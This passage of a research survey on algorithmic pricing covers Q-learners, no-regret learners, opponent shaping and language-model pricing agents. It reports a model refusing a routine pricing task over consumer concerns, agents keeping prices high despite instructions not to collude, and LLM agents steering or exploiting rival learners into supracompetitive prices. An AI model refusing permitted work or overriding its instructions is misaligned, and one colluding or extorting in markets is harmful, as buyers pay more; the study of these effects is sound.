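When Calvano and colleagues removed their Q-learners' memory, the collusion index Δ fell from 0.85 to 0.185. Much of what remained came from the list of available prices, since charging the nearest available price above the competitive one gives a Δ of about 0.12. The memoryless agents settled within 5,000 periods, and those not playing a best reply fell less than 2 percent short of the best-reply payoff. The memoryless agents also had a discount factor of zero and different learning settings, but the drop is consistent with the argument for memory.

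Other experiments had the opposite result. Calvano and colleagues report that in Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 study of Q-learners that choose quantities, short-sighted agents without memory cut their output even more than agents that could punish. *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024) studies sellers that set separate prices for different groups of buyers, and finds much less collusion with one-period memory than with none.

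High prices among memoryless agents must come from mutual error. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves for a family of algorithms that includes Q-learning that such prices eventually collapse if the agents explore enough, though its subtitle describes them as "slow to fall". Memory could lower prices in the short run if the larger table it requires disrupts this mutual error before the agents learn to punish.

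A Q-learner's table grows exponentially with the length of its memory. With m prices, n sellers and a memory of k periods, the learner can face m^(nk) situations. For two sellers and 15 prices, that is 225 situations with one period of memory, 50,625 with two and more than 11 million with three. Each situation needs an estimate for each of the 15 prices, so going from one period to two increases the table from 3,375 entries to 759,375. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* points out that an agent has to visit each entry many times.

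In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, random exploration alone updates each entry about 20 times. With a second period of memory, the same exploration would reach fewer than one entry in ten. To restore the original coverage, exploration would have to fade 225 times more slowly, so the share of random prices would take 225 million periods to fall to 2 percent, or about 4,300 years at one price every ten minutes.

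A four-seller market with one-period memory also has tables of 759,375 entries, so it gives a rough idea of the damage when exploration isn't extended. Calvano and colleagues found an average Δ of 0.56 in that market, compared with 0.85 for two sellers. Four sellers also face a stronger temptation to undercut, so the larger table probably accounts for only part of the drop. Averages may also hide some of the effect of memory. Siegieda simulated Q-learners that take turns setting prices, where one remembered one period and the other remembered none, one or two, and found that the averages covered a range of long-run price patterns.

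This obstacle is specific to tables. Hettich's DQN needed only 32 more weights to take in a third seller's price, so remembering both sellers' prices for a second period should add only about 64. A language-model agent can read a long price history without being enlarged, although what it does with that history may depend on whether it receives the raw prices or a summary. More capable learners can therefore use memories too long for a tabular Q-learner. For patient sellers who see each other's exact prices, the extra periods may raise prices very little, because one period already supports nearly every outcome that a longer memory would. Longer memory should raise prices more where prices are noisy or sellers are impatient, since an agent may need several periods of memory to recognise a deviation or to punish it severely enough.

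## Modelling opponents and minimising regret

A seller that remembers past prices can use them to try to predict how its rival will react to a price cut, or to identify which of its own prices have done badly and stop charging them. Both look like signs of a capable learner, but they can lead to different prices in the standard pricing game. A seller that foresees retaliation may hold the monopoly price, while two sellers that keep abandoning their worst-performing prices usually end up close to the competitive price.

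### Two kinds of regret

Regret is how much more an agent would have earned if it had followed a different rule in the past, given what the others did. Suppose a seller in the standard duopoly chose among three prices over ten periods. The last three columns show what each price would have earned per period against the price its rival charged.

| Periods | Own price | Rival's price | Earned | At 1.47 | At 1.66 | At 1.92 |
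|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.368 | 0.412 | 0.337 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.196 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.368 | 0.412 | 0.337 |
| Total over ten periods | | | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.04 | 2.28 |

External regret compares the seller's total earnings with what the best single price would have earned. Here that price is 1.66, which would have earned 3.04. The seller earned 3.10, so it has no external regret.

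Swap regret compares what the seller earned with what it could have earned by replacing some of its prices according to a rule, such as "charge 1.66 whenever you charged 1.92". That rule would have added 0.07, so the seller does have swap regret. Low swap regret is the stricter standard because "always charge 1.66" is also a replacement rule.

A no-regret algorithm's average regret per period shrinks towards zero, whatever its rivals do. But both measures of regret treat the rival's prices as fixed, which is unrealistic when the rival reacts. If two grim-trigger sellers hold the monopoly price of 1.92, each has an external regret of 0.074 in every period, because charging 1.66 would have earned more against the rival's 1.92. But charging 1.66 would have started a price war. An algorithm with low regret therefore can't sustain this kind of collusion, even when it is more profitable.

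### How low regret leads to competitive prices

If neither seller ever charges more than 1.92, any price above 1.66 earns less than a price of 1.66 would, whatever the rival charges. Sellers that learn from this stop charging more than 1.66. Once both have stopped, any price above 1.55 earns less than a price of 1.55 would. Repeating this reasoning rules out prices down to about 1.47, and similar reasoning rules out prices that are too low.

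*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, by Noam Nisan and Emmanuel Zerah, proves that very little skill is enough to start this process. An algorithm is domination-avoiding if it learns to almost never charge a price when one particular alternative would have earned more in nearly every past period. Two sellers using such algorithms end up within two steps of the competitive price on the list of available prices. With Calvano and colleagues' fifteen prices, they charge no more than about 1.55.

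Every algorithm with no swap regret meets this condition. Several algorithms that guarantee only low external regret also meet it, including multiplicative weights. This algorithm gradually shifts probability towards prices that would have done well. Nisan and Zerah ran it for a million periods in the standard duopoly, and it settled at the competitive price.

Bichler and colleagues proved a similar result for mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose a price once its average past profit is clearly below another's. Their proof covers linear demand, logit demand, and markets where the cheapest seller takes every buyer. The result still holds if profits are noisy or the sellers enter at different times.

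They also tested four bandit algorithms that the proof doesn't cover. One was a faster version of Exp3, since the versions known to be mean-based explore for too long to be practical. The others were ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling, which picks prices according to how likely they are to be the best. Each pairing chose among 21 prices for 250,000 periods in five duopolies, two of which had unequal sellers. Only UCB playing against itself kept prices high, and its results varied widely between runs. The effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. Each setting had only ten runs, but the other algorithms were consistently competitive. The next section covers a 2026 round robin in Munich that also included standard learners.

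### Why low external regret is not enough

Some patterns of high prices leave neither seller with any external regret. Nisan and Zerah construct one for a market where buyers must buy from one of the two sellers, supply costs nothing and μ is 1, so the competitive price is 2. Both sellers charge 4 in the same 96 percent of periods and 100 in the rest, and each earns about 3.85 per period. The best single price, about 95, would have earned only 3.63, because it undercuts the rare price of 100 but sells almost nothing in the other periods.

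The sellers do have swap regret. Whenever they charged 4, a price of 3.21 would have earned 2.21 instead of 2. An algorithm that looks only for the best single price misses this, and similar patterns can support prices as high as the sellers like.

This example shows that the external-regret guarantee permits much more than ordinary algorithms do. The two sellers would have to follow the same unusual schedule, and buyers would have to be willing to pay 100. The prices that the guarantee permits also depend on demand. Bichler and colleagues calculated price patterns that leave no seller with external regret in two small markets. With linear demand, the patterns they found stayed close to the competitive price, but when the cheapest seller took every buyer, they found patterns with high prices.

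### Why foresight changes the result

Memory alone doesn't let domination-avoiding sellers collude. Nisan and Zerah show that if a seller runs a separate copy of a domination-avoiding algorithm for each recent pair of prices, the combined algorithm is still domination-avoiding. Each copy compares prices only by what they earn today in its own situation, so the comparison leaves out the worse situation that a price cut today creates tomorrow.

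A Q-learner takes future profit into account, so it can give up profit today for more later. Nisan and Zerah compare this to the marshmallow test, in which a child who resists eating one treat gets a second. They see the inability to wait as the main limit of their result and expect "sufficiently clever" agents to escape it.

Foresight supports high prices only if the agent expects its rival to react. Suppose a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 is charging 1.92 and isn't sure what its rival will do. If the rival never reacts, undercutting to 1.66 in every period gains the seller 1.48 in present value. If the rival plays grim trigger, undercutting costs it 2.10. The seller should therefore keep its price at 1.92 if it thinks the chance that its rival plays grim trigger is more than 41 percent.

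Better opponent modelling makes this estimate more accurate, so it helps keep prices high when a real threat sustains them, but brings them down when they are high only because the agents are wrong about each other.

### High prices without threats

In these results, low regret protects buyers only if both sellers have it. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) showed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* what can happen when only one does. In their model, two sellers with no costs set prices between 0 and 1, and every buyer always buys from the cheaper one. The monopoly price is therefore 1, and the competitive price is close to 0.

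Seller 1 installs a no-regret algorithm. Seller 2 chooses a fixed set of probabilities for its prices and draws a new price from it each period, without looking at what seller 1 does. The result follows in four steps:

1. Seller 2's probabilities never change, so seller 1 faces a stable environment. To have no regret, it must almost always charge the price that earns most against those probabilities.
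2. If seller 2 picks every price between 0 and 1 with equal probability, a price p for seller 1 sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Seller 1 therefore learns to charge 0.50.
3. Seller 1 then earns 0.25 per period. Seller 2 makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.50, and earns 0.125. Together they earn 0.375 per period, which is also the average price that buyers pay.
4. Seller 2 can do better by choosing probabilities that make seller 1 equally happy with a wide range of prices. If its price is above p with probability 0.37/p, for every p from 0.37 up to 1, seller 1 earns about 0.37 anywhere in that range. A small adjustment then tips seller 1 towards the top of the range, and seller 2 also earns about 0.37.

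Buyers now pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this outcome numerically for lists of up to 200 prices. The guarantee they proved for seller 2 under random pricing is much weaker, at about 1 percent of the monopoly price, but it holds against every no-regret algorithm.

The two sellers need different capabilities. Seller 1 must learn well from its own results but needs no foresight. Seller 2 must know or discover how seller 1 learns, and it must resist always pricing just below seller 1. When seller 1 charges a price close to 1, undercutting it could earn seller 2 far more in the short term, but seller 1 would then learn to cut its own price.

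If seller 1's algorithm also has no swap regret, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per period by switching to any other algorithm. Seller 1 is already responding as well as possible to fixed probabilities. Seller 2 can't do better with a more elaborate plan, because Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in 2019 that a learner with no swap regret can't be manipulated any further. So this is neither mutual error nor tacit collusion in the usual sense. Neither algorithm contains a rule for punishing its rival, although seller 1's ordinary learning deters undercutting much as a punishment would.

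Something similar can happen in the standard duopoly without random prices. If seller 2 commits to a price of 1.63, seller 1, using a no-regret algorithm, learns to charge 1.54. Seller 2 earns 0.237 per period and seller 1 earns 0.291, compared with 0.223 each under competition. The profit version of Δ is about 0.36, and buyers' surplus falls from 0.715 to 0.614. Seller 1 earns more than seller 2, so each firm would rather be the one that learns. But if seller 2 replaced its fixed price with the same learning algorithm, both would return to the competitive price and seller 2 would earn less.

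This makes it harder to regulate pricing software one firm at a time, because an algorithm that prices competitively against a copy of itself can help keep prices high when it faces a different rival. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that it would be counterproductive for regulators to instead try to stop algorithms from passing information to each other through their prices. They prove that, in some games, algorithms with no swap regret can't avoid creating useful information through their play. This rules out the general principle that such algorithms can always avoid doing so, but the games aren't pricing markets, so the result doesn't show how much information competitive pricing needs.

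### Sellers that leave rivals out of the model

An agent can also model its rivals' prices without modelling their reactions. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that repeatedly estimate a demand curve and charge the price that looks best, with small random changes. Informed sellers include their rivals' prices in the estimate, while oblivious sellers use only their own prices and sales.

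In one of their duopolies, a seller's demand is 2.5, minus its own price, plus 0.4 times its rival's price, plus noise. Supply costs nothing, so the competitive price is 1.56 and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.08. Let r be how much the rival's price has tended to rise when the seller's own price rose by 1. If r is the same for two oblivious sellers, and their random changes fade away, their average prices settle at

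price = 2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4r)

If the sellers' prices have moved independently, r is 0 and both charge the competitive price. If they have moved perfectly together, r is 1 and both charge the joint-profit price. This is the misreading of demand described in the section on exploration.

In simulations where both sellers explored by similar amounts, prices mostly ended above the competitive level. When one seller explored much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. The seller that explores more learns its best reply correctly, while its rival generally doesn't, so each has a reason to explore more than the other. If both end up exploring permanently, prices move to the competitive level on average, but the random price changes still reduce their profits.

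Informed sellers avoid that cost. They learn the true demand curve and earn the competitive profit, even when some rivals are oblivious. So in Wu and Zeevi's comparison, every seller does best by being informed, and the market becomes competitive. This conclusion depends on oblivious sellers exploring permanently. If two oblivious sellers let similar exploration fade, they could earn more than informed sellers, as they did in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, but each could then gain by exploring more.

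Even the informed sellers predict a rival's next price only from the average of its past prices, and they maximise profit for the current period, so they have no reason to fear retaliation. This result shows that a better model of demand helps buyers, but not what would happen if the sellers could also predict their rivals' reactions.

### Better demand forecasts and the temptation to undercut

Predicting demand can also make collusion harder. *Collusion by Algorithm* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2019) models sellers who face changing demand and receive forecasts of it before setting prices. Accurate forecasts let colluding sellers adjust their prices to demand, but also let each seller see when undercutting would be most profitable.

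For example, suppose the number of buyers in the standard duopoly is equally likely each period to be half or one and a half times its usual level. Sellers who can't tell which is coming expect to gain 0.074 by undercutting the monopoly price, so grim trigger sustains that price at any discount factor above about 0.39. Sellers who can foresee a busy period would gain 0.111 by undercutting in it, with the same expected loss from the later price war, so they need a discount factor of at least 0.49. At a discount factor of 0.45, better forecasts therefore make the monopoly price impossible to sustain in busy periods, though a lower collusive price may survive.

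*AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2024) describes markets in which better forecasts raise prices when demand looks strong and lower them when it looks weak. Whether buyers benefit depends on the price sellers would otherwise have charged. If sellers are patient enough, the temptation to undercut never becomes strong enough to matter. In the example above, at a discount factor of 0.95, demand would have to reach about 29 times its usual level before undercutting became profitable. Sellers that change prices every few minutes are likely to be at least this patient.

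Q-learners show a similar pattern in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025). When the agents valued the future highly, they charged more in periods of high demand. At medium discount factors, they charged less in those periods, which reduced the incentive to undercut. They had learned to adjust their prices to this incentive instead of giving up on high prices.

Good demand forecasts also help sellers detect secret price cuts when they can't see each other's prices. Without such a forecast, a seller whose sales fall can't tell whether demand was weak or its rival cut its price. Martin and Rasch (2022) found that profits in such a market first fall and then rise as forecasts improve. With perfect forecasts, the outcome is the same as if sellers could see each other's prices.

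Miklós-Thal and Tucker think simple rules that follow a rival's price are a greater concern than better forecasts. With Egor Kudriavtcev, they ran a two-week pricing game in which business students competed in groups of three. Average prices were above the competitive level even when students had to set every price by hand, but they were higher in markets where students could use rules such as "match the lowest price", and the gap grew in the second week. A matching rule makes no forecasts, but it lets rivals predict that its owner will copy any price cut. The students set the rules themselves and could change them at any time, so the experiment tested people with better tools rather than algorithms that learn to collude.

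### Agents that shape how others learn

The opponent models discussed so far predict what a rival will do. Opponent shaping goes further by predicting how the rival will change its strategy as it learns, and then influencing that change. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced the best-known method, called LOLA. An ordinary learner improves its strategy as if its opponent's were fixed. A LOLA agent instead maximises

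V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' strategies, V₁ and V₂ are their long-run payoffs, and η is the size of the opponent's learning step. The added term is the change that the opponent is about to make to increase its own payoff. That change depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose a strategy that makes its opponent learn something useful to it.

Ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting against each other. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that two LOLA agents usually learn tit-for-tat, cooperating after the other cooperates and defecting after it defects. An opponent facing this strategy learns that it doesn't benefit from defecting.

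LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. A later method, M-FOS, needs no explicit model of the opponent and learns from how the opponent changes over many rounds of training. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), M-FOS independently found a strategy that game theorists had identified only a few years earlier. Such strategies are extortionate, meaning that the opponent does best by cooperating but the extorting agent takes the larger share of the gains.

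Language models can also shape how their opponents learn. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small, two-billion-parameter models to play repeated games. When both were ordinary learners, they learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In the main experiment, one model updated its strategy after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after 100 rounds and saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its behaviour affected the other model's updates. The shaper steered its opponent into exploitable outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games, and towards cooperation in games where both sides gained from it.

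An agent may learn to model its opponents without a special method. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained against varied, simple opponents learned to identify their opponent and adapt during play. Adapting made them vulnerable to extortion by other learners. When two agents that had learned to extort trained against each other, the same ability to adapt let each push the other towards cooperation.

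In a market, cooperation between sellers means high prices. The two-price version of the standard duopoly is a prisoner's dilemma, so two tit-for-tat sellers could keep the price at the monopoly level of 1.92. Extortion would help buyers only a little. In the example from the section on mutual error, seller 1 undercuts every fourth period and its gain over the competitive profit is twice its rival's, but buyers are only slightly better off than under monopoly.

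It is less clear that learners would find these strategies in a realistic market. The experiments above use small games in which each player has a few moves and there are no buyers. A seller with 15 prices has to detect how its behaviour affects a rival's learning while demand and other sellers are also changing. It also has to wait for the rival to update several times before it can judge the effect, which takes far longer if the rival updates weekly than if it updates hourly. The evidence shows that opponent shaping can produce the kinds of strategy that support high prices, but not how often or how quickly pricing agents would learn them.

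### Which rival the model describes

Opponent modelling moves sellers towards competition when the model predicts only the rival's next price. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers have this kind of model, and so would any seller that simply chooses the best reply to its forecast. Opponent modelling also moves sellers towards competition when a seller learns from an accurate model that a high price depends on a mistake, because it can then undercut safely.

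Better prediction favours collusion when the rival really would respond to a price cut and both sellers care enough about the future. A price-matching rule or an ordinary no-regret learner can be enough, even without deliberate punishment, and simple, consistent behaviour makes the response easier to foresee. If pricing tools become better at prediction while many firms still use simple rules, the better tools may therefore keep prices high even when their rivals cannot plan a punishment.

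A seller can exploit its rival when only one of them understands how the other learns. That seller might undercut a slow rival, as Hettich's DQN agent did to a Q-learner, and buyers would gain until the rival caught up. If it looks further ahead, it may earn more by training its rival to keep prices high and taking the larger share. The section on unequal agents covers other attacks on a rival's pricing algorithm.

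## Language-model pricing agents

A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text and then trained again to follow instructions. The text covers demand, undercutting and price wars, so unlike the learners in the earlier sections, the model has a good deal of information about markets before its first sale. A firm can therefore ask it in plain words to maximise profit and let it set prices the same day.

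### How a language model sets a price

In each period, a program sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, the cost of the product and a table of recent prices and profits. The model writes some reasoning and then a price. Its weights don't change while it sells, so everything it learns about this market has to be in the prompt, either in the table or in notes it wrote for itself in the previous period.

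Learning within the prompt can be very quick, because one surprising result can change the next price completely. Fish and colleagues print the history of an agent that opened at 1.50 while its rival opened at 3.75. The agent then tried prices between 1.65 and 2.50. In period 8 both sellers charged 1.85, and in period 9 both charged 1.80, which gave each of them 97 percent of the monopoly profit. A Q-learner would still be choosing almost every price at random at that point.

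### A test that most early models failed

Before letting any agents compete, Fish and colleagues gave each of five models a market to itself for three runs of 300 periods, because a high price means little if the agent can't tell which prices are profitable. With one product and no rival, a seller's best price is about 1.80, a little below the two-product monopoly price of 1.92.

GPT-4 found the best price in all three runs. GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant never settled near it, and Llama 2 Chat 13B couldn't keep to the required answer format. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once on the grounds that pricing advice might "take advantage of consumers". A refusal on those grounds reflects the model's disposition, so even this simple test doesn't measure capability alone.

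GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every period.

### Two prompts and two price levels

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 for their main experiment, which ran in December 2023 and January 2024. Two copies played the standard duopoly for 300 periods. Each received the last 100 periods of data on both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. The prompt gave the unit cost and a price above which no customer would buy, but not the demand formula, and it didn't mention that the rival was also a program. The researchers multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case the size of the numbers affected the model's choices.

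The experiment compared two prompts, P1 and P2, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to explore different strategies and to put long-run profit first. P1 added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability". P2 suggested trying risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and said that undercutting a competitor typically increases the quantity sold. Neither prompt mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

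Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices over the last 50 periods. With P2, the average price was 1.69 and average profit corresponded to a Δ of 0.55. With P1, prices were significantly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. P1 agents also knew that undercutting sells more, so the wording seems to have changed their focus rather than their knowledge.

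When a P2 agent competed with a P1 agent, the P2 agent charged less and earned more. The P1 agent also charged less than it did against another P1 agent, so giving one firm the P2 prompt can lower prices at both.

A variant of P2 tested whether impatience would lower prices by telling the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. The average price was 1.685, almost exactly the same as with P2. The test is weak because the prompt gave no discount rate, and even quite impatient sellers can sustain the monopoly price in this market.

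### Price wars in the agents' notes

The agents' plans suggest one reason why prices stayed high. Of the 88,419 sentences of plans that Fish and colleagues collected, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one, and 60 percent of the 221 came from P1 agents. A model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones, so the researchers ran an experiment that they call implantation:

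1. They took a finished run back to one of its early periods, from period 2 to period 13.
2. They replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, copied from a P1 agent, and deleted its other notes.
3. They let the agent set its next price and compared it with the price in the original run.

In 3,024 such tests, the implanted sentence raised the price by 0.039 on average, or about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Implanted sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

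The content of the replacement sentences must affect prices, because both tests deleted the agent's notes but moved prices in opposite directions. The deletion itself could also have some effect. The price-war sentences changed prices more for P2 agents (0.058) than for P1 agents (0.020), as would be expected if P1 agents were already avoiding price wars without writing about it. The tests measure only the next price, so they don't show how much concern about price wars contributes to the final price level.

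It is less clear that an undercut would have led to a price war. In the last 200 periods, after a rival's price fell by 0.10, a P1 agent lowered its own price by about 0.010 on average and a P2 agent by about 0.002. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But the agents adjusted gradually, and even if the rival's cut were permanent, a P1 agent would eventually lower its price by only about 0.020, while the most profitable response would be a cut of about 0.04. The agents' responses do not indicate punishment, because they were smaller than those of ordinary competitors would be.

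The agents may therefore have been avoiding a price war that would never have happened. If so, the high prices were a mutual error. Testing this would require calculating the deviation gain, which is hard when an agent's strategy depends on several pages of text.

### Newer models and longer runs

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, with reasoning effort set to "high". Over 21 runs of 300 periods, the average price at the end was 1.79 and the average profit gives a Δ of 0.43. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, Δ would have been 0.89, so prices must have varied a lot between runs or between the two sellers. After two years of progress the agents were still not competitive, but GPT-5.2 earned clearly less for its sellers than GPT-4 had with the same prompt.

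A small test by Keystone, a consultancy, had the opposite result. In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues ran GPT-4o and o3-mini in the same duopoly with a prompt almost identical to P1, but for 3,000 periods and with only eight runs per model. Prices drifted down as the agents experimented less. The reasoning model, o3-mini, reached the competitive price within 500 to 700 periods. GPT-4o took longer, and in some runs it had not reached that price by the end. Bagaria and colleagues suggest that smarter models react to each other faster and therefore compete sooner.

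They changed both the model and the length of the runs, so it is hard to say which mattered. Fish and colleagues stopped after 300 periods, and o3-mini hadn't yet reached the competitive price by then either. Both results could be right if high prices fall slowly, and the GPT-5.2 runs were too short to rule this out. The two Keystone models also differed in basic skill. As a monopolist, o3-mini found the best price within 50 periods in every run. GPT-4o found it in only about a third of runs and needed 300 to 500 periods, so some of its high prices may have been mistakes.

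How long the delay lasts for buyers depends on how often sellers change prices. 600 periods take about four days if prices change every ten minutes, but more than a year and a half if they change once a day.

DeepSeek-V3.1 also set higher prices with the original P1 prompt than with the original P2 prompt, but its prices were lower overall than those of earlier models. In Garra's replication, 76 percent of the P1 runs ended above the competitive price, and only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With P2, the average price was below the competitive one. The same change of wording can therefore raise one model's already high prices and move another model's prices from competitive to supracompetitive.

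Explicit warnings have equally unpredictable effects. A warning added to the prompt reduced supracompetitive pricing among Garra's agents but didn't end it. Agents built on DeepSeek-R1 kept their prices high even when instructed not to collude, according to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). Yet in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a similar instruction lowered prices to 29 percent below the competitive level.

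### Four models, four habits

Lee's September 2026 experiment shows most clearly how much models differ when everything else stays the same. Each of the four sellers received a shortened version of P1, results from the last 20 periods, and its own notes of up to 80 words. Each run lasted 200 periods, and each combination of models had 20 runs. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano. The table gives results for the last 50 periods, and a run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

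| Sellers | Mean Δ | Average price | Settled runs, of 20 | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 0 | 1.33 | – | 1.02 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1 | 2.05 | – | 0.36 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | 0.24 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | 0.86 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | 0.35 |
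| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 0.57 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 | 0.81 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | 0.98 |

Claude and Gemini sellers captured 72 to 79 percent of the monopoly rent, the extra profit that monopoly would bring over competition. DeepSeek sellers captured 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none, but their buyers were worse off than under monopoly. In 14 of the 20 GPT markets, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. The GPT agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, so the market followed whichever seller had moved last. Testing GPT-5 nano as a monopolist would show whether it can find a profitable price at all.

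In 4 of 20 runs, the Gemini sellers persisted in a large pricing mistake. All four opened at 3.00 and stayed there, each earning about 0.034 per period, less than half the competitive profit. If one seller had cut its price to about 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00, it would have earned 0.54, 16 times as much. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Sellers with slightly better judgement would presumably have cut their prices, which would have benefited buyers.

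The more successful high prices don't seem to depend on retaliation either. After period 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18 percent. The undercuts were mostly ordinary price changes, so a very deep cut might have provoked a stronger reaction. But a seller that priced only slightly below the others could usually keep the extra profit.

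The agents' comments about price wars are a poor guide to their prices. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 percent of periods and Claude agents in 4 percent, although the Claude agents set much higher prices. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, writing about price wars was associated with higher prices, but every agent in that experiment used the same model.

### Who raises the price and who collects

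Lee's markets give no clear evidence that sellers with different models find it harder to settle on a high price. The average Δ was 0.31 with mixed models and 0.40 with identical ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Which models were combined mattered more than whether they differed. Gemini opened at 3.00 and stopped cutting its price early, so it tended to leave the whole market at a high level. Claude opened at 2.50 and followed its rivals down for the first 30 periods, so a market with Claude and DeepSeek ended much lower. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep almost any market from settling. Only 6 of the 60 markets that paired GPT with one other model settled.

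Gemini did not profit much from raising the price. In markets shared with DeepSeek, it charged 1.85 on average while DeepSeek charged 1.79. That six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek sellers a Δ of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. Across all pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Economists call this pattern price leadership, where the leader keeps the price up and the others charge slightly less and take more of the buyers.

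The market with one of each model was close to competitive, which is good for buyers if firms choose different suppliers. This is also the most reliable of the results from markets that mixed models. The effects in the two-model markets were no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven combinations.

### One model under two interfaces

Lee tested different models with the same interface. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich instead varied the interface and used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, for every seller (*How language model agents reshape price competition*, 2026). Two sellers offered identical products, which cost them 0.10 per unit. Buyers would pay up to 0.36, and they all bought from the cheaper seller.

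One interface, modelled on that of Fish and colleagues, showed the agent both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods and had it set a price every period. The other had the agent act only once every 25 or 50 periods, and showed it a summary of what each of its own prices had earned, but not its rival's prices. The agent then assigned a probability to each of 21 prices, and a program used those probabilities to draw the price for each period.

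Agents with the first interface kept prices so high that buyers received 15 percent of the available surplus, compared with 95 percent with the second interface. The agents that acted every 50 periods had the same profit-oriented prompt as those with the first interface, so the prompt doesn't explain the difference.

To find out which part of the interface mattered, Bichler and colleagues went back to the standard duopoly and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each version. They measured how far prices had moved from the competitive level (0) to the monopoly level (1):

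- Asking for a list of probabilities instead of one price left prices at about the monopoly level.
- Showing fewer periods of raw history didn't lower prices either.
- Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, and so did replacing the raw history with a summary.
- The complete second interface, with 50 periods between decisions, brought the index down to 0.13.

The agents' notes changed in the same way. The agents discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of their notes when they saw raw histories and rival prices, but in 3 to 6 percent when they saw summaries and rival prices were hidden. The model was equally able to think about an opponent in both cases, but had much less reason to with the second interface.

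Bichler and colleagues also built a simple formula that imitates the agents with the second interface. It gives each price k a score:

score of k = v − β × (number of steps by which k is above m)

Here v is the recent profit at price k, m is the price the agent has used most often lately, and β is a penalty for going higher. The agent mostly repeats its recent prices and otherwise prefers prices with high scores. Only upward moves are penalised, so two such sellers push each other towards the competitive price. In simulations with new random draws, the formula's predictions were within 0.020 of the agents' final prices on average.

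Hiding prices doesn't always protect buyers, however. When an agent that saw raw prices faced one that saw only a summary of its own results, the lower of their two prices averaged 0.26, far above the competitive range of 0.10 to 0.126. The better-informed agent kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales that it could charge more. When both could see each other's prices, the average rose to 0.356, almost the maximum. Each average comes from a single run.

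### Language models against ordinary learners

The high prices under the first interface are unusual because standard algorithms nearly always price competitively in that market. Bichler and colleagues tested seven of these algorithms, including Exp3, UCB and PPO, in every possible pairing for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. Pairings with UCB reached competitive prices less reliably, and two copies of UCB stayed close to the maximum price.

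Most of these learners were slow to reach competitive prices. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 periods, while pairs that could work out what every price would have earned did so within the first 10,000, as the earlier results on counterfactual learning would suggest.

A language model can take advantage of that slowness. Agents with the second interface, acting every 25 periods, earned 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit over 2,000 periods against Exp3, UCB, PPO and another bandit algorithm. They earned it by undercutting their rivals, and buyers kept 72 to 84 percent of the surplus. A firm could therefore have good reason to adopt such an agent even if it did not expect prices to rise.

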